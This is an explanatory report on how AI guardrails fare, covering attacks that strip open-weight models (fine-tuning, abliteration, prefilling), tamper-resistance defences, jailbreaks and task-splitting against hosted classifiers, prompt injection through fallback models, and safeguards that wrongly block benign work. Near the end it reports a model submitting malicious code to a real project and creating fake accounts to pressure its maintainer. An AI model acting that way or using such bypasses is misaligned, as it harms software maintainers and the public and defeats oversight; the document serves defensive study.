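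People often object that stripped models add little danger because the same information is in libraries and on websites. If a determined person could find it there in an afternoon, removing the guardrails only saves that person some time.

For comparison, Tech Against Terrorism ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded how much each model's answer added. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond the search results. Of the 27 models, 15 went beyond publicly available information in at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and the testers judged that nine had given accurate, usable instructions at least once. Nobody tested whether a real attacker would get further with the answers than without them, but the results still contradict the claim that chatbots only repeat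 what a search would find.

OpenAI examined a different version of the objection, which compares a new model with the open-weight models people can already download. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it further in hacking and, with access to a web browser, in biology.

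In biology, much of the improvement came from removing the refusals. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused them all, while the altered version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of OpenAI's biology tests it scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged would not meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early.

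OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the existing danger, and released it. The company was judging its own product, but it did not give rival models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's total danger as well as the increase over existing models, because small increases can add up. If each of five releases scores 4 points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, yet the fifth scores 16 points higher than the first.

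### Kimi K3

Such steps can add up quickly in hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Between the launch and the release of the weights, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version.

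The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not in any.

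UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Its one success in ten doesn't mean that it could break into a well-run company, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The evaluators turned off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its guardrails did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Stronger refusals would have helped only while Moonshot ran the model. CAISI noted the same limit in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

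For now, Kimi K3's size restricts who can use it in private. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. A good gaming graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes of memory. But a criminal group could rent enough computers, or pay someone abroad who runs the model without checking what it is used for.

A search engine can explain how an attack works, but the user still has to carry it out, and few people have the skill. A model that can work through the steps does that work for them, so the objection that the information is online anyway has little force here. Discussing the progress of open-weight models, UK AISI warned that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may be available without the same safeguards (quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, 2026).

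## Can a model be built so that its guardrails survive modification?

Researchers have been trying to build guardrails that would survive if users retrained an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Some try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model or scramble how the model processes it. Others train the model against a simulated attacker or keep dangerous material out of its training data.

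They usually measure success in training steps, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of examples. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a model's resistance as the smallest number of steps t for which

E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε.

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t steps of the attacker's training, L is the model's error on the material the attacker wants it to learn, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as a success. E is the average over random differences between runs. The number of steps needed to succeed depends on the attacker's method as well as on the model, so a claim to resist 1,000 steps means little without a description of the attack.

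Most of the experiments below use the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to weapons. Guessing at random scores about 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a score in the forties is weak evidence that a model knows the subject.

### Unlearning and circuit breakers

Unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model to do badly on a set of dangerous texts while still doing well on harmless ones. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the dangerous texts towards random noise. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues found that RMU cut Llama-3-8B's biology score from 70.5% to 31.2% and its general knowledge score by less than two points (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). After they attacked the model with fine-tuning, its biology score rose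 to an average of 64.9%, consistent with Deeb and Roger's tests.

Circuit breakers also work on the model's activity. The developer trains small low-rank updates at several layers to keep activity on harmless text unchanged and to move activity on harmful text to a right angle from its original direction. Later layers then can't use what earlier ones computed about a harmful request.

An earlier comparison cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers were the most tamper-resistant defence. But in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers on Wikipedia articles, its knowledge of dangerous biology quickly returned. General articles could hardly have taught it that material, so most of the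 knowledge must have been dormant in the model.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method of their own, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It begins by suppressing the dangerous knowledge with an unlearning method, and then repeats a cycle 750 times:

1. An inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps.
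2. An outer loop measures how well the attacked copy handles dangerous material and calculates a change to the weights that would make it do worse.
3. The outer loop applies this change to the original weights, together with a second change that protects performance on harmless text.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · H(θ),

where attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. D is low when the attacked copy fails on dangerous material, H is low when the model still does well on harmless text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Tracing exactly how each original weight affects all 64 attack steps would be very expensive, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

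The definition of failure in D mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded large errors, the model made enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps.

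The TAR model scored 28.1% on biology before tampering and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. TAR substantially reduced general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the versions for biology, chemistry and hacking. It was much less effective at preserving refusals, and the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

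### What other researchers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the original code to rerun three of the attacks on the published TAR model. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the random choices made during training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five runs of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

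The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first team reported its results correctly but ran too few attempts. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten attempts will work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks failed because the first few steps of fine-tuning caused updates so large that they left the model useless. When training started more gradually, the knowledge came back reliably. TAR's resistance had come partly from an instability that careful engineers avoid anyway.

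Low-rank fine-tuning, one of the most common methods, largely defeated TAR even in the original tests. Averaging hid this additional weakness because only two of the 28 attacks in a later version of the paper used that method.

RepNoise, another defence that pushes harmful activity towards noise, fared no better. Its developers had reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues largely undid it by fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones.

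The lead developer of RepNoise later published similar results in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The team retrained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous biology. The table gives their results at one ordinary training speed.

| Defence | Biology score before | Steps of retraining | Biology score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 23 | 61% |
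| RMU | 26% | 30 | 63% |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 63% |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 64% |

TAR lasted at least twice as long as the others. At the slowest speed tested, it still held the score to 31% after 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a faster speed.

Developers of defences often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. TamperBench's results were no more encouraging.

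### Attacks that involve no training

A defence called SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It trains the model so that updates that improve its harmful answers point in roughly the opposite direction to updates that improve its harmless ones. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful material therefore damages its general ability.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav got around SEAM and TAR without fine-tuning. They used two well-known methods: abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights, and prefilling, which starts the model's answer for it. Abliteration was much more effective than prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to two sets of test requests.

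| Version of the model | BeaverTails, before → after abliteration | AdvBench, before → after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% |

These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it, which favours the attacker. With just ten versions, chosen in advance, the rate still reached 70% for SEAM on BeaverTails, and 15% for TAR. Kuo and colleagues also trained their TAR models against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, so models trained with the original method might have held up better.

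SEAM and TAR are meant to stop an attacker from teaching the model harmful behaviour, but here the attacker only had to stop it from refusing. Kuo and colleagues added abliteration to the attacks simulated in training, but this cut the success of their attacks by only 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal activity at much lower cost.

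### Simulating longer attacks

TAR prepares a model for 64-step attacks, while a real attacker can run thousands of steps. Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute because TAR runs a new simulation for every update. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* presented PATCHER, a method that uses less compute. It runs one long attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to give safe answers with both its current weights, θ, and the attacked weights, θ + δ, reusing the same δ for many updates.

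Suppose a defence needs 750 updates and each simulated attack takes 1,000 steps. Running a new attack for each update would take 750,000 steps, but reusing each attack for 50 updates would take 15,000. The old δ becomes less accurate as the model changes, though the paper proves that the resulting error grows slowly under certain conditions.

On a small model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER cut the rate of harmful answers after an attack by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of test requests, compared with ordinary safety training, the next-best method on all three. Those attacks all used the same collection of harmful examples. With another collection, PATCHER's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. An attacker can choose the collection, so the weaker result is a better guide to security. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training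 in all of these tests.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Rosati and colleagues examined how far a defence can get by slowing the attacker's training. For the simplest training method, the standard bound on the number of steps is proportional to

(L × d / ε)².

L measures how sharply the slope of the error can change as the weights change, d is the distance from the current weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the precision required. A defender can do little about d, because a general-purpose model already starts close to the weights most fine-tuning aims for, which leaves L. Making L ten times larger multiplies the bound by 100, but for the fastest method of this type it multiplies the bound by only about three, because that bound grows with the square root of L.

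Their own defence, SpecDef, raises L without changing the model's answers. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef could replace it with one layer that multiplies by 2,000 and another that multiplies by 0.001. The result is the same, but raising the second number by only 0.001 doubles the output. The attacker has to make much smaller updates, and eventually they are too small for the computer to register. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds.

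In this simple example, an attacker who knew about the trick could multiply the two numbers together and get 2 again. Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that slow training, including SpecDef, and make training fast again, though this requires a linear increase in the model's size. They still think these defences could help stop people from removing guardrails by accident.

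### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent their models from learning dangerous biology at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on filtered data. The filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. This caught 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.
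2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times what the researchers' other defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had defeated the circuit breakers, didn't change their biology scores. But the researchers ran these attacks themselves and acknowledge that different attacks might work better.

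The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no defence survived an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the text could read it without the model's help. This is reasonable for a small model that can only repeat what a passage says, but less reassuring for one that can combine twenty papers into a plan. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and that nobody had tested whether a large model lacking the relevant knowledge would also search less well.

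Filtering may also be harder to get right in a stronger model. O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak by 2025 standards, and larger ones might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why.

Filtering the training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have not been consistently harder to turn toxic, perhaps because being offensive takes no specialised knowledge. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter out for another reason, which is that people learn to attack and to defend from the same material.

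O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the training data so that the filtered models would learn wrong answers, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Locked or missing

Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated material shouldn't bring back knowledge that a defence has really removed. TAR, RepNoise and circuit breakers all failed versions of this test, so they had locked the capability rather than removed it. The filtered models passed, which suggests they lacked the knowledge.

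A missing capability isn't necessarily hard to add. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will resist tampering. Deeb and Roger's definition of deletion doesn't cover how quickly a model would learn the removed information from an attacker who already has it, and a model that knows general biology may learn it fast.

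A few harmless examples can open a lock, but an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge needs texts that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. They think collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, far more than the computing.

Filtering also keeps knowledge from honest users, such as vaccine researchers, and a filtered model has no locked copy of that knowledge for authorized users to unlock. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could let trusted users connect it to a restricted library. With an open-weight model, anyone who had a copy of the library could do the same.

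### Is a higher removal cost worth having?

A defence can be useful even if someone will eventually break it. It can stop a company from removing guardrails by accident, and it can deter people with little money or skill. It can also give people time to prepare, for instance by improving vaccines or fixing software before attackers can use a model against it. Qi and colleagues compare such a defence to a safe rated to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful if guards can arrive within that time.

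How long a defence lasts depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the EA Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' test cost about $200. A defender might want a defence that will cost at least $10,000 to remove throughout the next three years.

| Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Removal cost needed today | Compared with $200 |
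|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (better hardware only) | About $27,000 | 137 times |
| 4.2-fold (better hardware and methods) | About $741,000 | 3,700 times |

The second row is less certain because it assumes that methods will keep improving at the recent rate. Both rows leave out the cost of the data. Larger models cost more to fine-tune per step but may need fewer steps, and the essay reports finding no published measurements of the net effect. The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch limits what anyone will pay to unlock one, and that cost is also falling.

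Unlike safes, which a burglar has to open one at a time, a model's guardrails need to be removed only once, because whoever removes them can publish the modified model. If removal costs C and n people download the result, the cost per user is C/n. At $741,000 and 10,000 users, that is about $74 each. A removal cost therefore protects the public only as long as everyone able and willing to pay it keeps the result private.

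This objection is very strong for refusals. Many people who publish stripped models seem to want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, and they remove the guardrails against weapons along with everything else. If the model had never learned the dangerous biology, these hobbyists would publish a model that no longer refused questions about it but couldn't answer them. Somebody would have to restore that knowledge deliberately, and far fewer people have a reason to do that or to share the result. Filtering therefore offers some protection against copying that the other defences lack, at least for specialised knowledge that a developer can find and remove before training.

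## How well do guardrails hold when the developer hosts the model?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can alter it, but customers of a hosted model can usually only send it requests. To get a forbidden answer, they have to find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past the guardrails. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in an area rather than on one or two.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, so any difference in what they will do comes from the safeguards around them.

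### How Fable reroutes risky requests

When Fable's safety classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected *distillation*, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic considers an answer from Opus far better for the user than a refusal.

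Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a two-stage check for hacking. First, a probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking in the model's internal activity and sends whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model. The second model's output and the probe's result together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This presumably takes less compute than running the second model on all traffic.

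Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. In the table, an exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and a penetration test is a break-in that the system's owner has authorised.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
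| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, though some blocks happen by mistake |

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that barely gets past the classifiers should then reach harmless or borderline material rather than the most dangerous material.

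At launch the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most of the people they interrupted were probably innocent. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse and the classifiers catch every one. At a 5% trigger rate, they would interrupt 50 sessions in every 1,000, and 49 of those would be innocent. Dianne Penn, who manages products at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first, but the company wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could.

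Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 described a safeguard that targeted requests about developing advanced language models, but users got no notice when it intervened. Soon after the launch, Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those caught by the other safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

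### What testers found

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak. Another of Anthropic's partners sent Fable harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of discovery. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r). This falls to 5% when r is about 0.003, so the result is compatible with one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours. Some testers also achieve more per hour than others. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic describes as a brief initial testing window.

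In September, the testing company Trajectory Labs partly succeeded in getting around Fable 5.1's guardrails. It spent about 74 hours and used more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by giving Fable harmless-looking pieces of the task and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

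A second company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

Trajectory's four sessions suggest a weakness that better classifiers may not fix. A filter can check a single conversation, but the harm may appear only when someone combines the results of several. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests, but it cannot see what the same person asks another company's model.

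### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order required the company to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

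The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also asked eight models to write the demonstration code, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

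This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. It is weaker evidence that the guardrail was working, since Anthropic's stated policy is to block the automatic writing of exploits. Officials reading Amazon's report may not have known whether the same technique would unlock more dangerous capabilities.

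Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

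Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could withdraw it from every user at once and return it with a different guardrail. Moonshot could not have done this with Kimi K3 after publishing the weights. However, Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

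After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, where each level is several times more serious than the last. The rating adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of its other scores. If Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, Amazon's technique would rate at or near 0.

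The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious on this scale as competing models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have rated as severe, but the same output would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. The scale helps a developer decide what to fix first. But Wallace and colleagues' warning about open-weight models also applies here, because each step can add little to what is already available while the total danger grows.

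### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If a fraction p of attempts gets through and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | If the classifier blocks 99% | If it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

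"Over 99%" could mean either column, and the difference would matter to an attacker willing to keep trying. A success with this technique may not be very useful, because Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The difference matters more for a jailbreak that gives access to something dangerous.

Account bans reduce the attacker's chances. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and that each blocked attempt has a probability b of leading the developer to ban the account. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

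0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × b).

If b is 5%, the chance is about 17%, and if b is 20%, it is about 5%. With ten accounts, an attacker would raise these figures to about 84% and 39%, provided the developer doesn't connect the accounts. Bans therefore work much better if new accounts are hard to get, for instance if each requires a different identity document or bank card.

Real attempts aren't independent either, because a classifier tends to treat the same wording the same way each time. In the extreme case, 1% of wordings always get through and the rest never do. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen wording 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% that independent attempts would give. But a wording that works once will keep working, and other people can copy it until the developer finds out.

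Attackers can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make a lethal mixture. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe. A criminal doing the same would leave thousands of suspicious requests in the developer's records, so the attack would have to succeed before someone acted on them.

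### How the effort needed for a jailbreak has changed

The most useful measurements come from the AI Security Institute, whose experts try to break the safeguards of leading models before criminals do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. UKTN (2025) reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute still bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested.

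The 40-fold figure describes the best-defended models in the areas their developers care about most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team (which attacks systems to find their weaknesses) said one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other categories of harm. He attributed the improvement to the effort and money developers put into safeguards, and said more capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak.

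More recent results don't show the time continuing to rise at that pace. In May 2026, The Star reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This isn't directly comparable with the five hours for biological misuse, because the model and subject were different. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the hours an expert spends, even if the total number of prompts rises.

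Six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,200. That is less than many companies spend on a routine security test, but far more than the $5 or less that Arditi and colleagues estimated for stripping the guardrails from a large open-weight model. A jailbreak for a hosted model also works only until the developer blocks it, whereas a stripped open-weight model stays stripped. Few people have the skill to find such a jailbreak, although one who does can share it.

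### What the safeguards cost honest users

When Fable came back in July, some users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programming blog, an outside benchmark soon showed that the cause was a classifier passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, not a change in Fable's weights.

Anthropic then loosened the safeguards in stages. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while keeping them for dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which lets every user look for flaws in source code. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. By Anthropic's count, the new cyber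 safeguards block 60% fewer legitimate requests than before.

The best measure of what remains comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks unrelated to hacking, in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points between their scores to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. The gap is equivalent to three or four of the 66 tasks, or about 8% of the Mythos score. With a standard error of about two points on each score, chance alone could produce a gap this large roughly one time in 14 if the two runs were independent. Anthropic's explanation is still convincing because the company could see which tasks triggered the classifiers. Anthropic also says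 the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so customers may lose less than this.

Rerouting requests to protect the public from a powerful model's knowledge can leave individual customers with an assistant that is easier to manipulate. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. The blog describes a test in which the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from the fallback model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers by Fable 5.1. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifiers reroute the requests that look most dangerous. But Anthropic also found that the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

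Anthropic keeps the same arrangement for the models announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

### Why fine-tuning services reopen the gate

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the hosted model on them. The weights never leave the developer's servers, but the customer can change them, which hosting otherwise prevents. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals this way.

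Screening the examples customers upload for fine-tuning isn't enough, because harmless examples can also weaken refusals and customers can disguise harmful ones. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked innocent, and the resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Testing each fine-tuned model helps catch refusals weakened by accident, but it may miss a model that misbehaves only when a request takes a particular form.

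Classifiers outside the model offer more protection, because a customer who fine-tunes the model doesn't retrain them. They may still need adjusting after fine-tuning. A probe, for example, learns to recognize dangerous requests from the original model's internal activity, which fine-tuning changes. The safest course is to offer fine-tuning only on weaker models, or to treat it as a form of vetted access, restricted to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

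### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards

Anthropic can lift Fable's safeguards one area at a time. Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend or maintain critical software. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer biology and chemistry questions but keep the cyber safeguards. OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers and partners fuller access to its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

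By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which was open only to American organisations. It recommended that security specialists use another model, Opus 5, until its Cyber Verification Program included Mythos. When it released version 5.2 in November, it expanded both programmes and invited organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity to apply for access to Mythos.

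A developer can also share a capability without giving customers direct access to the model. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their software and suggest repairs. Customers see the flaws it finds but can't give the model their own instructions, so using it against someone else would be much harder.

Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that everyone who works there will behave well. One user quoted by paddo said that Anthropic lifts the safeguards for a whole organisation rather than for individual users. If so, a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password gets the same access as the security team. Anthropic can at least look for misuse afterwards, because its 30-day record covers Mythos as well. It couldn't do this with the version of Claude it supplied to the Pentagon.

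### The July 2026 test

Anthropic lifts safeguards for some organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

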